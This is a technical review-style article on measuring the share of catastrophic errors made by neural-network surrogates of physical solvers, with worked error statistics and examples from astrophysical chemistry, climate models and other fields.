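# Catastrophic-error frequency as a safety metric for learned surrogates of physical models

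## Learned surrogates and the scores used to judge them

A learned surrogate is a trained model, usually a neural network, that approximates the output of a physical model with less computation. Many authors call it an emulator. The original physical model, or the numerical method that solves its equations, is the reference solver. Researchers train the surrogate on the solver's output and treat that output as correct when testing the surrogate.

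Researchers mostly score a surrogate by its average error over many test cases. That average can be small even when a few predictions are badly wrong, and in some uses those errors determine whether people can rely on the surrogate. Catastrophic-error frequency complements the average by measuring the share of cases in which the error exceeds a stated tolerance, set at a size that would do real damage.

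### What a surrogate replaces

A typical case comes from simulations of star formation. The program divides a cloud of gas into cells and advances them through time in small steps. At each step, a chemistry solver takes the density, temperature and abundance of each chemical species in a cell, and returns the temperature and abundances a short time later. These affect how the gas cools and therefore how it collapses. A simulation with a million cells and ten thousand steps calls the solver ten billion times.

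*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (Janssen, Branca and Buck, 2026) explains why each call to the solver takes so much computation. The solver has to integrate coupled differential equations, one for each species and one for the temperature. The equations are stiff, meaning that some reactions finish almost at once while others take longer than the gas needs to move. The solver therefore has to use implicit methods, which solve a system of equations at every internal step. The number of reactions also grows faster than the number of species (the larger of the paper's two networks has 37 species and 287 reactions). On a parallel computer, processors with easy cells sit idle while others finish the hard ones. *NeuralPDR* (2025), which presents surrogates for the chemistry of gas clouds under strong starlight, describes the computation needed to combine such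 chemistry with three-dimensional gas dynamics as "enormous".

A neural network replaces the integration with a fixed sequence of matrix operations. In most designs, these take the same time whatever the state of the gas, and they run well on graphics processors. For training data, Janssen and colleagues ran a standard solver from 2,048 to 8,192 starting states per dataset and recorded each run at 100 moments over 10,000 years. Given a starting state and a time, the network returns the state at that time. In *Neural-Network Chemical Emulator for First-Star Formation*, Ono and Sugimura (2025) built a surrogate for the gas that formed the first stars, over densities spanning 21 powers of ten. No single network could learn the whole range accurately enough, so they split it into five parts and trained separate networks for each. The surrogate ran about ten times faster than numerical integration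 on an ordinary processor, and more than a thousand times faster for large batches on a graphics processor.

The host simulation is the larger program that calls the surrogate and uses its output. Examples are the gas-dynamics code in the chemistry case and a weather model that calls a neural network for its radiation calculations.

### Who acts on the output

The harm done by a bad prediction depends heavily on how the prediction is used. Suppose an astronomer queries a chemistry surrogate once, to interpret an observation of one cloud. A wrong answer spoils only that interpretation, and the astronomer has a fair chance of noticing that it looks odd and checking it with the reference solver. This protection is weaker when an algorithm queries the surrogate. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), a review, lists optimisation, control and inverse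 analysis (working back from observations to causes) among the common uses of surrogates. An optimiser may even converge on a poor design because the surrogate wrongly predicts excellent performance for it. The review calls for reliable error estimates wherever decisions rest on a surrogate.

Errors do more damage when the surrogate runs on its own output, with each prediction serving as the input for the next. A large error then corrupts every later state in the run. Small errors can also ruin a run by accumulating, as Ono and Sugimura explain. If the time step is very short, the real change in the gas over that step may be smaller than the network's typical error. Each update then adds more error than real change, and over thousands of updates the solution drifts away from the true one. They instead predict the change over a longer interval, in which the quantity changes noticeably, and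 scale it down to the short step.

A surrogate that drives a host simulation has both problems, and its errors also spread to quantities it does not predict. A wrong temperature in one cell gives a wrong pressure, which pushes gas into neighbouring cells, and the next calls to the surrogate may start from states unlike any in the training data. Nobody checks each of the ten billion predictions during the run. Janssen and colleagues suggest that approximation error may be why astrophysicists have not yet widely adopted surrogates in their leading simulations.

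### Measuring error in dex

Abundances are hard to score because they differ so much in size, by as much as 30 powers of ten in Janssen and colleagues' data. An absolute error reflects only the common species, since a rare one can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without noticeably changing the total error.

Relative error, which divides the error by the true value, instead penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. If a species has a true abundance of 10⁻⁸, predictions of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰ are both wrong by a factor of 100, but their relative errors are 9,900% and 99%. The relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 100%, however bad the prediction is. Dividing by tiny true values also makes relative error unstable.

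Taking logarithms first removes the asymmetry. If $x$ is the reference value and $\hat{x}$ the prediction, the error in dex is

$$|e| = |\log_{10}\hat{x} - \log_{10}x|.$$

One dex is a factor of ten, so both predictions above are off by 2 dex. An error of 0.3 dex is roughly a factor of two. A drawback of this scale is that a factor of ten counts the same for a species with no influence on the gas as for one that controls its cooling. Janssen and colleagues accept this and weight all species equally, arguing that the real importance of each is hard to quantify.

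### The standard scores

For $N$ test cases, let $y_i$ be the reference value (here the logarithm of an abundance), $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction, $e_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ the error and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the reference values. Three scores average over all cases:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|e_i|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

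The mean absolute error (MAE) weights each error in proportion to its size. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging, so large ones weigh more. R², the coefficient of determination, compares the squared errors with the spread of the reference values. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the mean of those values. The same errors therefore give a higher R² on a test set whose reference values are more spread out.

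Other scores come from sorting the absolute errors by size. The median is the middle error, and the maximum is the largest. The $p$-th percentile is the smallest error for which at least $p$ per cent of the errors are less than or equal to it.

In a made-up example, ten test cases have log-abundances of −10, −9 and so on up to −1, and their absolute errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 2.00 dex.

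| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| MAE | 0.245 dex |
| RMSE | 0.634 dex |
| R² | 0.951 |
| Median error | 0.05 dex |
| 90th-percentile error | 0.08 dex |
| Maximum error | 2.00 dex |

Nine of the predictions are within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, and one is off by a factor of 100 (2 dex). The MAE is not close to any of the individual errors. R² still looks respectable because the abundances span nine powers of ten, and a single 2 dex error is modest compared with that spread.

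Real surrogates show a similar range. On chemistry like that of the early universe, the most accurate network that Janssen and colleagues tested had a mean error of 0.094 dex, or a factor of about 1.24. Its 99th-percentile error was 0.693 dex, a factor of about five, and its maximum error was 3.47 dex, a factor of nearly 3,000.

Researchers in this field are often dissatisfied with average errors. In *PDEBENCH*, a collection of test problems for surrogates of partial differential equations, Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues (2022) report the maximum error alongside the RMSE. They use it to measure the local worst case and as a rough sign of whether repeated steps will stay stable. They found that RMSE on test data was a poor guide to quality, particularly in turbulent flow. In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) similarly argues that large-scale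 patterns dominate the RMSE in weather forecasting, so a forecast without any medium-sized structure can still get an excellent score. Counting rare large errors would not necessarily reveal this fault, because the detail is lost everywhere.

Ono and Sugimura report something closer to a failure count. Their surrogate's relative error stayed below 10% in over 90% of randomly sampled states, for every quantity except one rare ion. Like a catastrophic-error rate, this figure combines a tolerance with a share of cases. But 10% is a tolerance for good predictions, so the remaining cases could be wrong by 11% or by a factor of a thousand.

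### Offline tests, rollouts and coupled runs

All of these scores depend on how the test produces its inputs. In an offline test, researchers feed the surrogate stored inputs and compare each output with the reference solver's output for the same input. The surrogate's outputs are not fed back as inputs, so one bad prediction does not affect the next case. Once the solver's outputs are stored, the test takes little compute and can cover very many cases.

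In a rollout, the surrogate takes its own output as its next input. Janssen and colleagues divided their 100 recorded time points into segments of ten and started each segment from the state the network had predicted at the end of the previous one. Mean errors rose or barely changed, and the ranking of the models could change. On one dataset, a plain fully connected network had a mean error of 0.259 dex, against 0.613 for a rival design, when both predicted directly from the true starting state. In the rollout, its error was 0.719 dex, against 0.667 for the rival. Shorter segments, which reuse predictions more often, increased the errors further.

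A rollout still leaves out the host simulation, where gas motion also changes the abundances between chemistry calls. A coupled run includes this effect because the surrogate replaces the reference solver inside the host simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, describe a coupled run for the collapse of a star's core, where the host code calculates the energy exchanged between neutrinos and matter once per cell per step. They replaced that routine with a network, started a fresh collapse, and counted the steps until the code's own checks stopped it, for instance because the gas had left the range of its physical tables. They also checked whether the state stayed physically sensible during the run. They note that surrogates for this kind of routine regularly reach an R² above 0.99 offline, which does not establish whether the simulation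 will then work.

### The sense in which the metric concerns safety

Safety has a narrow engineering meaning here. The metric counts failures large enough to harm whatever relies on the output, whether a design, a forecast, or a host simulation, which may crash or, arguably worse, finish with a wrong result. Janssen and colleagues use the word this way when they say that uncertainty estimates, which can flag doubtful predictions, provide "additional safety". They also warn that good average accuracy may not be enough if a surrogate occasionally makes catastrophic errors.

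The harm an error does depends on what the user needs as well as on the error's size. In the same tests, errors in temperature were far smaller than errors in chemical abundances, and a large abundance error did not necessarily come with a large temperature error. A simulation that mainly uses the temperature might remain usable despite abundance errors that would ruin a study of one rare molecule. Janssen and colleagues concede that the effect of a given error on a later simulation is difficult to determine, so setting any tolerance requires some judgement about the intended use.

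### Early history of the concern

Weather and climate modellers ran into rare large errors well before today's surrogates, with neural networks that were tiny by comparison. Much of their models' computing time goes to "model physics", the calculations of radiation, clouds and similar processes in each column of air. In 1998 Chevallier and colleagues published NeuroFlux, a network-based scheme for infrared radiation that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts later used operationally (Belochitski and Krasnopolsky, 2021, *Robustness of neural network emulations of radiative transfer parameterizations*). Vladimir Krasnopolsky and co-workers in the United States followed with networks for ocean waves in 2002 and for a climate model's infrared radiation in 2005.

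By 2007 the American group treated large errors as a problem separate from ordinary accuracy. *Hybrid Numerical Climate and Weather Prediction Models*, an outline for a conference talk by Krasnopolsky and Fox-Rabinovitz, listed "controlling a small amount of larger approximation errors" as a separate challenge. A two-page note by Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski, *Compound Parameterization for a Quality Control of Outliers and Larger Errors*, explained that extreme errors were very unlikely but had many more chances to occur in a simulation covering decades. Their climate model had filtered such errors out, but they did not want to count on every other model doing so.

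A year later, Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008) published figures in *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*. They tested a network for solar heating of the atmosphere on a year of independent data. Its RMSE was 0.19 kelvin per day, but its most extreme errors were −46.1 and +13.6 kelvin per day, the first more than 240 times the RMSE. They attributed these errors to inputs that the training data covered too thinly, which are hard to avoid when a network has over 200 inputs. The errors mostly had little effect on the climate model, although in one long run the typical error doubled for a time around the 24th year. An ocean wave model was much more sensitive. When a network calculated how waves exchange energy, the model became unstable within a few hours.

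They concluded that accuracy on a test set was "necessary but not sufficient", and required a full run of the host model alongside a control run with the original scheme. To use the network "safely", they also let the model switch back to that scheme when a large error seemed likely. Krasnopolsky (2020), in *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics*, later wrote that a small test error is normally enough in ordinary machine learning, but that inside a larger model small errors can accumulate and the system can drift to the edge of the training data.

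Later experience has been somewhat more reassuring. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky installed radiation networks from 2011 in an American weather model that had changed considerably in the decade since, with carbon dioxide about 10% above the training values. The model stayed stable through two seven-month runs, but these runs used an older cloud scheme because the networks had produced physically impossible values for the heat leaving the atmosphere when combined with the new one.

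## How a good average can hide rare, large errors

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two surrogates that predict the logarithm of a chemical abundance. Surrogate A is always off by 0.02 dex, or about 5%. Surrogate B is off by 0.01 dex, about 2%, except once in 10,000 predictions, when it is off by 1 dex, a factor of ten. B's scores are

$$\mathrm{MAE}_B = 0.9999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 0.0101,$$

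$$\mathrm{RMSE}_B = \sqrt{0.9999 \times 0.01^2 + 0.0001 \times 1^2} = 0.0141.$$

A scores 0.02 on both, because all its errors are the same size.

| Score | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.0200 dex | 0.0101 dex |
| RMSE | 0.0200 dex | 0.0141 dex |
| Median error | 0.02 dex | 0.01 dex |
| 99th-percentile error | 0.02 dex | 0.01 dex |
| Maximum error | 0.02 dex | 1 dex |
| Large errors per step, million cells | 0 | about 100 |

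B scores better on every measure of error except the maximum. It also has the higher R², which on a fixed test set depends only on the RMSE. Yet in a host simulation with a million cells, B makes about 100 large errors per step, or about a million over ten thousand steps. These errors don't show up in the 99th percentile because they occur in only about 0.01% of cases, well within the 1% that lie above it.

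The figure of 100 per step holds if the simulation's cells resemble the test cases. But if B fails only in one kind of gas, such as gas just behind a shock wave, the simulation may run for a long time without a large error and then produce thousands in a single step.

B could still be better. If the user only wants the total amount of a molecule in the cloud, a tenfold overestimate in one cell out of 10,000 changes the total by about 0.1%, and B is more accurate everywhere else. If a single bad cell can stop the run, A is clearly better. The mean-error scores are the same in both situations, so they are not enough to choose between A and B.

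A would have better scores than B only if B failed far more often. If B fails in a share $q$ of cases, its MAE is $0.01 + 0.99q$, which reaches A's 0.02 only when $q$ is about 1%, or 10,000 large errors per step. A has the lower RMSE once $q$ passes 0.03%, but that is still 300 large errors per step.

### What a mean implies about the tail

A small mean does put some limit on the number of large errors. Suppose a share $P$ of the errors are at least $t$ in size. Those errors alone contribute at least $tP$ to the mean, so $tP$ cannot exceed the MAE. This is Markov's inequality:

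$$P(|e| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{t}.$$

The same argument applied to the squared errors gives a form of Chebyshev's inequality:

$$P(|e| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{t^2}.$$

Both hold for any distribution of errors. For A and B they give the following limits.

| Share of errors at or above the tolerance | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dex: actual | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 dex: Markov limit | 2% | 1.01% |
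| 1 dex: Chebyshev limit | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 dex: actual | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 dex: Markov limit | 20% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 dex: Chebyshev limit | 4% | 2% |

At 1 dex, Markov's limit for B is about 100 times the actual share. Chebyshev's is only twice as high as the actual share, because half of B's mean squared error comes from its rare failures. At 0.1 dex, Markov's limit is too high by a factor of about 1,000 and Chebyshev's by about 200. Both limits also make B look safer than A at every tolerance, because they depend only on scores on which B does better.

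Markov's limit is the tightest that the MAE alone can give. A surrogate that was exactly right in 98.99% of cases and off by 1 dex in the other 1.01% would have the same MAE as B and reach the limit. An MAE of 0.0101 is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 10,000 large errors per step.

In principle, a surrogate's average error could be low enough to guarantee that large errors are rare. To guarantee an average of no more than one error of 1 dex or more per step in a million cells, a surrogate would need an MAE of 0.000001 dex or an RMSE of 0.001 dex. The lowest mean error that Janssen and colleagues obtained for any chemistry surrogate was 0.024 dex, which they reached by averaging the predictions of five networks.

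### Assuming that errors are Gaussian

Much stronger conclusions follow if the errors have a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero. The RMSE then fixes the whole distribution. The MAE is about 0.8 times the RMSE, the 95th percentile is about twice the RMSE, and the share of errors larger than $t$ is

$$P(|e| > t) = 1 - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{RMSE}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. For B, an error of 1 dex is 71 standard deviations from zero, and the formula gives it a probability below $10^{-1000}$. A simulation that called the surrogate ten billion times should never see one. B would in fact produce about a million.

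Lees and Kim (2021), in *SEMULATOR*, based an accuracy requirement on this assumption. They trained networks to replace SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, in predicting the output voltages of circuits that do neural-network arithmetic with analog currents. Their theorem starts from a tolerance $t$ and a desired probability $p$ of staying within it, and gives the largest mean squared error (the square of the RMSE) that would be good enough. The formula in their proof is

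$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(p)}\right)^2.$$

(The theorem as printed leaves out the square and halves the tolerance, but their worked figure follows the proof.)

The proof relies on a lemma that a network trained on mean squared error has Gaussian errors. Lees and Kim do not prove the lemma, and it is false in general. Minimising squared error is the ideal way to fit a model if the errors are Gaussian, but it does not make them Gaussian. As Duraisamy explains, such training pushes a network towards the average outcome for each input. The spread around that average can still have any shape.

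Surrogate B would easily meet the SEMULATOR requirement. The formula requires a mean squared error below about 0.024 to limit errors of 1 dex to one in ten billion predictions. B's mean squared error is 0.0002, about 120 times lower, yet B fails once in 10,000 predictions.

Lees and Kim's own example was much less demanding. They asked for a 30% chance of an error below 0.001, a test of typical errors that depends less on the shape of the tail. They also considered directly measuring the share of errors within the tolerance, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but thought this contentious for networks with several outputs.

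Measured errors can be very far from Gaussian. *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (Pernot, Huang and Savin, 2020) compared a learned model with MP2, an approximate quantum-chemistry calculation, using a more computationally demanding calculation as the reference. The learned model was a kernel model, an older kind of machine learning than neural networks, and it predicted a molecule's energy from its similarity to molecules in the training set. Over 6,211 test molecules, it had a slightly lower MAE than MP2 (1.26 against 1.31 kilocalories per mole) but a higher 95th-percentile error (4.7 against 3.35). It was more accurate than MP2 for errors below about 3 kilocalories per mole and less accurate above that.

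The RMSE did rank the two methods correctly in that case, with values of 2.44 for the learned model and 1.67 for MP2. Pernot and colleagues also computed the kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. MP2's errors had a kurtosis of 3.3, and the learned model's had 29. The learned model's errors looked like a mixture of two populations, 83% with a standard deviation of 0.87 and 17% with one of 5.5. The model was in effect very good on most molecules and poor on the rest, and the MAE averaged over both groups.

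A histogram of the errors can also hide a rare, large one. In *Application of deep learning to the estimation of normalization coefficients*, Skrunes, Destouches and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compute scaling factors for a system that combines ocean observations with an ocean model. Its mean error over 170 test maps was 0.4%, and the histogram of errors looked roughly Gaussian, but one grid point was off by 32%. In a Gaussian distribution with that mean error, a 32% error would be more than 60 standard deviations from the center. The main histogram stopped at 5%, so the outlier appeared only in a separate plot of each map's largest error.

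A warning sign that is easier to check is a mean error well above the median. *Neural Modal Decomposition* (2026) describes a surrogate that predicts how electronic components pass signals between their ports. On components with more ports than those in its training data, a small group of difficult cases pulled the mean error well above the median. This check would not catch surrogate B, whose mean error is only 1% above its median.

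### Chemistry surrogates compared by mean, percentile and maximum

The example of A and B is artificial, but Janssen and colleagues provide some evidence of how often rankings change in practice. They used CODES, their own benchmarking program, to compare four kinds of network as chemistry surrogates on four datasets.

Two of the datasets describe primordial gas, with nine chemical species and 46 reactions. The other two describe molecular clouds, using the larger network of 37 species. One dataset in each pair is "parametric", meaning that the strength of the starlight and the proportion of heavy elements also vary from case to case. The starting states cover the allowed ranges evenly and do not follow the frequencies found in real gas.

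The four kinds of network were:

- FullyConnected, a plain network that takes the starting state and the desired time as one input.
- MultiONet, which handles the state and the time in two separate networks and multiplies their outputs together.
- LatentNeuralODE, which compresses the state to a few numbers, moves these forward in time with a learned differential equation, and then expands them again.
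- LatentPoly, which works like LatentNeuralODE but uses polynomials in time in place of the differential equation.

For each network and dataset, the program tried between 165 and 255 configurations and scored them by 99th-percentile error and running time. The researchers then picked a compromise between the two by hand. They left out the maximum error, reasoning that including it would focus the search on rare failures at the expense of most predictions. The final scores pool all species (with temperature counted as one) and all times in the test set.

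| Dataset | Network | Mean (dex) | 99th percentile (dex) | Maximum (dex) | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial | FullyConnected | 0.094 | 0.693 | 3.47 | 11.8% |
| | MultiONet | 0.343 | 2.47 | 6.24 | 38.5% |
| | LatentNeuralODE | 0.661 | 3.04 | 6.88 | 80.6% |
| | LatentPoly | 0.843 | 3.35 | 7.07 | 90.8% |
| Primordial parametric | FullyConnected | 0.259 | 1.74 | 14.5 | 33.4% |
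| | MultiONet | 0.613 | 5.96 | 18.5 | 41.6% |
| | LatentNeuralODE | 0.693 | 3.32 | 14.8 | 81.7% |
| | LatentPoly | 0.743 | 3.43 | 14.2 | 85.4% |
| Cloud | FullyConnected | 0.035 | 0.384 | 4.33 | 3.5% |
| | MultiONet | 0.034 | 0.326 | 6.36 | 4.1% |
| | LatentNeuralODE | 1.92 | 4.55 | 8.64 | 100.0% |
| | LatentPoly | 1.64 | 4.70 | 8.36 | 99.9% |
| Cloud parametric | FullyConnected | 0.244 | 2.80 | 16.9 | 15.0% |
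| | MultiONet | 0.121 | 0.831 | 9.43 | 16.3% |
| | LatentNeuralODE | 1.51 | 4.80 | 14.7 | 99.7% |
| | LatentPoly | 1.37 | 4.51 | 13.5 | 99.7% |

On the parametric primordial data, MultiONet has a lower mean error than LatentNeuralODE (0.613 against 0.693 dex) but a much higher 99th-percentile error (5.96 against 3.32 dex). The worst 1% of predictions are therefore wrong by a factor of at least about 900,000 for MultiONet and 2,000 for LatentNeuralODE. Of the four networks, MultiONet has the second-lowest mean error and the highest 99th-percentile error.

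In the parametric cloud data, the median is the misleading score, since the worst half of the predictions could become much worse without changing it. FullyConnected has a slightly lower median relative error than MultiONet (15.0% against 16.3%), but its 99th-percentile error is 2.80 dex against 0.831 dex, a factor of about 630 against 7. Here the mean error does reveal the difference, at 0.244 dex against 0.121 dex.

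The 99th percentile can also hide large errors. On the plain cloud data, MultiONet is slightly better than FullyConnected on both the mean and the 99th percentile, but its largest error is 6.36 dex, a factor of about two million, compared with 4.33 dex, a factor of about 20,000, for FullyConnected. This is weaker evidence than the other two cases because the maximum depends on a single prediction, and Janssen and colleagues regard it as statistically unstable.

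Such reversals are a minority. The four networks form six pairs on each dataset, 24 in all. Ranking by the 99th percentile instead of the mean changes which network is better in three of the 24 pairs, and ranking by the maximum changes it in seven. Choosing the network with the lower mean error therefore usually also gives the one with smaller tail errors. The counts are rough, because each set of scores comes from one trained network and some of the differences are tiny.

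In the table, the mean also seems to become a poorer guide to the tail as surrogates improve. For Gaussian errors, the 99th percentile is about 3.2 times the mean. The ratio is between 2.4 and 4.8 for LatentNeuralODE and LatentPoly, which are inaccurate almost everywhere, and between 6.7 and 11.5 for the much more accurate FullyConnected and MultiONet. Compared with the latent models, these two networks have proportionally smaller typical errors, but their largest errors are not reduced as much.

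### Why large errors gather in certain places

Large errors mostly occur in particular kinds of cases. They have several plausible causes, which often occur together, so it is hard to measure how much each contributes.

Thin training data is probably the best-supported explanation for rare, large errors. The grid point where Skrunes and colleagues' network was off by 32% had coastline on several sides, and one of its inputs was 10.2, while the largest training value was 7.5. But an input of 8.6 elsewhere in the test set was also outside the training range and caused no comparable error.

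Covering every combination of inputs is difficult even for a small problem. Janssen and colleagues count ten dimensions in their simplest dataset. Splitting each into a low half and a high half gives 1,024 combinations, so the dataset's 2,048 starting states amount to two per combination. They note that their sampling method does not add cases where the surrogate performs poorly.

Pernot and colleagues tested whether targeted training data would reduce large errors by moving the 350 molecules with the most extreme errors from the test set to the training set and retraining the model. The 95th-percentile error fell from 4.7 to 2.49 kilocalories per mole, whereas moving 350 random molecules reduced it only to 3.15. But this comparison overstates the benefit of targeting, because it also removed the hardest molecules from the test set. Removing them without retraining already lowered the error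 to 2.71, so learning from them accounts only for the drop from 2.71 to 2.49.

The failures also show that rarity in the training data does not fully explain large errors. The model failed on all 12 test molecules with one chemical formula missing from the training set. But it did well on the molecules with the most double bonds and rings, although almost none of their formulas appeared in training, and its second-largest error was on a molecule whose formula had 17 training examples.

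Sometimes the inputs are well covered but certain outcomes are rare. Ehebrecht, Scharle and Atzmueller (2026), in *ELADO*, studied Poisson's equation, which describes, for example, steady heat flow through a material whose conductivity varies from place to place. All the conductivities lay within a fixed range, yet a few arrangements gave solutions with far higher peaks than the rest, with no simple way to recognise them in advance. The researchers trained four networks on 1,000 ordinary cases and tested them on 500 cases with peaks above the 95th percentile of the training set.

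All four networks' errors were about 1.6 to 2.9 times as large on these high-peak cases as on ordinary ones. The Galerkin Transformer had a lower mean error than OFormer on an ordinary test set (1.98% against 2.49%) but a higher one on the high-peak cases (5.66% against 4.73%). These errors are modest compared with those of the chemistry surrogates, but choosing between the two networks by their average error on ordinary cases would still have selected the less accurate one for high-peak cases.

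Sharp transitions are another likely cause, because neural networks learn smooth patterns much faster than fine detail. Duraisamy showed this by training a network on a sum of four waves of equal height. The network took 158 times as many training iterations to learn the shortest wave, with 15 cycles across the interval, as to learn the longest, with one cycle. A network that has not learned the fine detail will blur a sharp front. The blurring affects few points, but the error at each can be nearly as large as the jump. If an abundance rises by 4 dex across a narrow temperature range and the network predicts the halfway value throughout, it is wrong by 2 dex at both ends of that range.

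Skrunes and colleagues found a similar pattern along coastlines, where the ocean map changes abruptly. Giving the network each point's distance from the coast as an extra input reduced the large errors there, but errors at grid points next to a coast were still up to ten times larger than those further away.

Steep regions are often also thinly sampled, so the two explanations can be hard to separate. In *A Hybrid Neural Network Emulator for M1 Neutrino Reaction Rates*, Qiu, Radice and colleagues (2026) trained a network to calculate how matter emits and absorbs neutrinos when two neutron stars merge. The typical error was about 1.3% in the hot, dense material that makes up most of the merged star, but 5.6% in dense, cooler material at the edge of the sampled range. The reaction rates change fastest near such edges, where the training data are also sparse. Enlarging the network or cutting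 the training data to 30% barely changed its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the remaining error comes mainly from poor coverage of the rarest conditions, but they have not yet tested this by adding data there.

Their results also show how easy cases can make a median look better than it should. The network calculates only the reactions that take the most computation, and the original code calculates the rest exactly. For some of the combined rates, the median error was between 0.05% and 0.2%, while the 90th percentile was between 7% and 13%. The median is low because in most cells the exact part makes up most of the combined rate, so the network's error barely affects the total.

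The evidence on stiff equations is weaker. A network that replaces a stiff solver has to reproduce brief, abrupt changes as well as slow ones. Janssen and colleagues suggest that LatentNeuralODE and LatentPoly may have done badly because compressing the state smooths out the fast changes. They present this as a hypothesis and did not compare errors with stiffness case by case. The hypothesis also would not explain the largest errors of FullyConnected, which does not compress the state.

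Ehebrecht and colleagues measured a related property, the sensitivity of the equation's solution to its input. They changed each input slightly, solved the equation again with the reference solver and compared the relative change in the solution with that in the input. Cases with large network errors tended to have high sensitivity. Sensitivity differs from stiffness, since the fast reactions in a stiff system often shrink small differences between states. The pattern suggests that some cases are hard because of the equation itself, and that more data may only partly help.

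The training objective, or loss, can make all of these problems worse. Networks are usually trained to reduce the average error over the training set, and common cases dominate that average. If surrogate B is trained to minimise the MAE, removing all of its large errors lowers the loss by about 1%, the same gain as reducing every ordinary error from 0.01 to 0.0099 dex. With mean squared error, the large errors account for half of the loss, so removing them would halve it. Even then, the loss only penalises failures that occur in the training data.

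Researchers can counteract this by giving rare cases more weight in the loss. Qiu and colleagues weighted rare but important conditions eight times as heavily as others. When they removed all the weights, the 90th-percentile errors rose by factors of 1.7 to 2.7. That test also removed weights that balanced the different outputs, so it does not show how much the emphasis on rare cases helped by itself. The extra weight may also have increased errors just outside the favoured region, where they reached about 6% in one band of conditions, compared with 2.4% at neighbouring temperatures.

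Ehebrecht and colleagues tried adding more hard cases to the training set instead. They sorted new cases by the error of one network, a Fourier neural operator, and trained on equal numbers from each level of difficulty. This reduced that network's error by about 30% on a test set built the same way, but increased it by about 20% on ordinary cases. The Galerkin Transformer improved on both, while OFormer did not improve on the hard cases. The experiment left out errors above the 99th percentile, so it does not show whether this approach would reduce the most extreme failures.

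## Defining a catastrophic error and computing the error-free frequency

The catastrophic-error-free frequency is the share of test cases in which the surrogate's error stays within a stated tolerance. For $N$ cases with errors $e_i$ and a tolerance $\tau$, it is

$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{|e_i| \le \tau\},$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The catastrophic-error rate is $1 - F(\tau)$. Surrogate B, which is off by 1 dex once in 10,000 predictions and by 0.01 dex otherwise, has an error-free frequency of 99.99% at a tolerance of 0.5 dex.

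Every test case counts equally in this formula. The result can mislead if some kinds of case are more common in the test set than in use, or less common. Weights correct for the difference:

$$F_w(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{|e_i| \le \tau\}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of cases like case $i$ in use divided by their share in the test set. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test cases describe gas just behind a shock wave, and that a surrogate fails on nine of these and on one of the other 900. The unweighted error-free frequency is 99.0%. The weighted frequency is 99.8% if shocked gas accounts for 1% of the calls in the real simulation, and 97.2% if it accounts for 30%.

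A test set like that of Janssen and colleagues, which covers the allowed range of conditions evenly, needs such weights before its failure rate can predict anything about a simulation. Nobody knows the right weights before the simulation has run. For choosing training data, Janssen and colleagues suggest approximating the real distribution with small simulations that use the reference solver. The same runs could supply the weights. However, weighting cannot make up for conditions that the test set lacks, and a few cases with very large weights can determine the whole result.

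No published paper appears to use the exact phrase "catastrophic-error-free frequency", so anyone who uses it has to define it. The quantity goes by several names. *As Simple as Possible but No Simpler* (Mathews, Leja and colleagues, 2023) compares rates of "catastrophic outliers", and *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) reports a "failure fraction". *SEMULATOR* (Lee and Kim) writes it as a condition, $P(|e| < 0.5 \times 10^{-s}) > p$, in which the tolerance is half a unit in the $s$-th decimal place. Whatever the name, the number depends on how the error is measured, where the tolerance is set, and what counts as one case.

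### Choosing the error measure

The formula takes one error value per case. For a chemical abundance, the error in dex is a sensible choice. Relative error is a poor choice for counting failures because it never exceeds 100% for an underestimate. With a tolerance of 100%, a prediction of three times the true value counts as a failure, but a prediction of one billionth of the true value passes.

Adding a minimum value to the denominator would keep relative error from becoming very large for rare species. Janssen and colleagues decided against this because it discounts errors on every species rarer than the chosen minimum, whether or not those species matter.

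If a prediction consists of many values, the researcher has to combine their errors. *Dalek* (2020) describes a surrogate for TARDIS, a program that calculates the spectra of exploding stars. The paper reports both the largest and the mean fractional error over the wavelengths of each spectrum. In 99% of test spectra, the largest error was below 4.9% and the mean error was below 1.4%. The median of the largest errors was 1.6%. With a tolerance of 1.6%, at least 99% of the spectra are therefore acceptable if judged by their mean error, but only half are if judged by their largest error.

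The network in *Dalek* learned the logarithm of each spectrum, but the evaluation used ordinary units because astronomers compare predicted and observed spectra in those units. The best error measure for training is therefore not always the best for counting failures.

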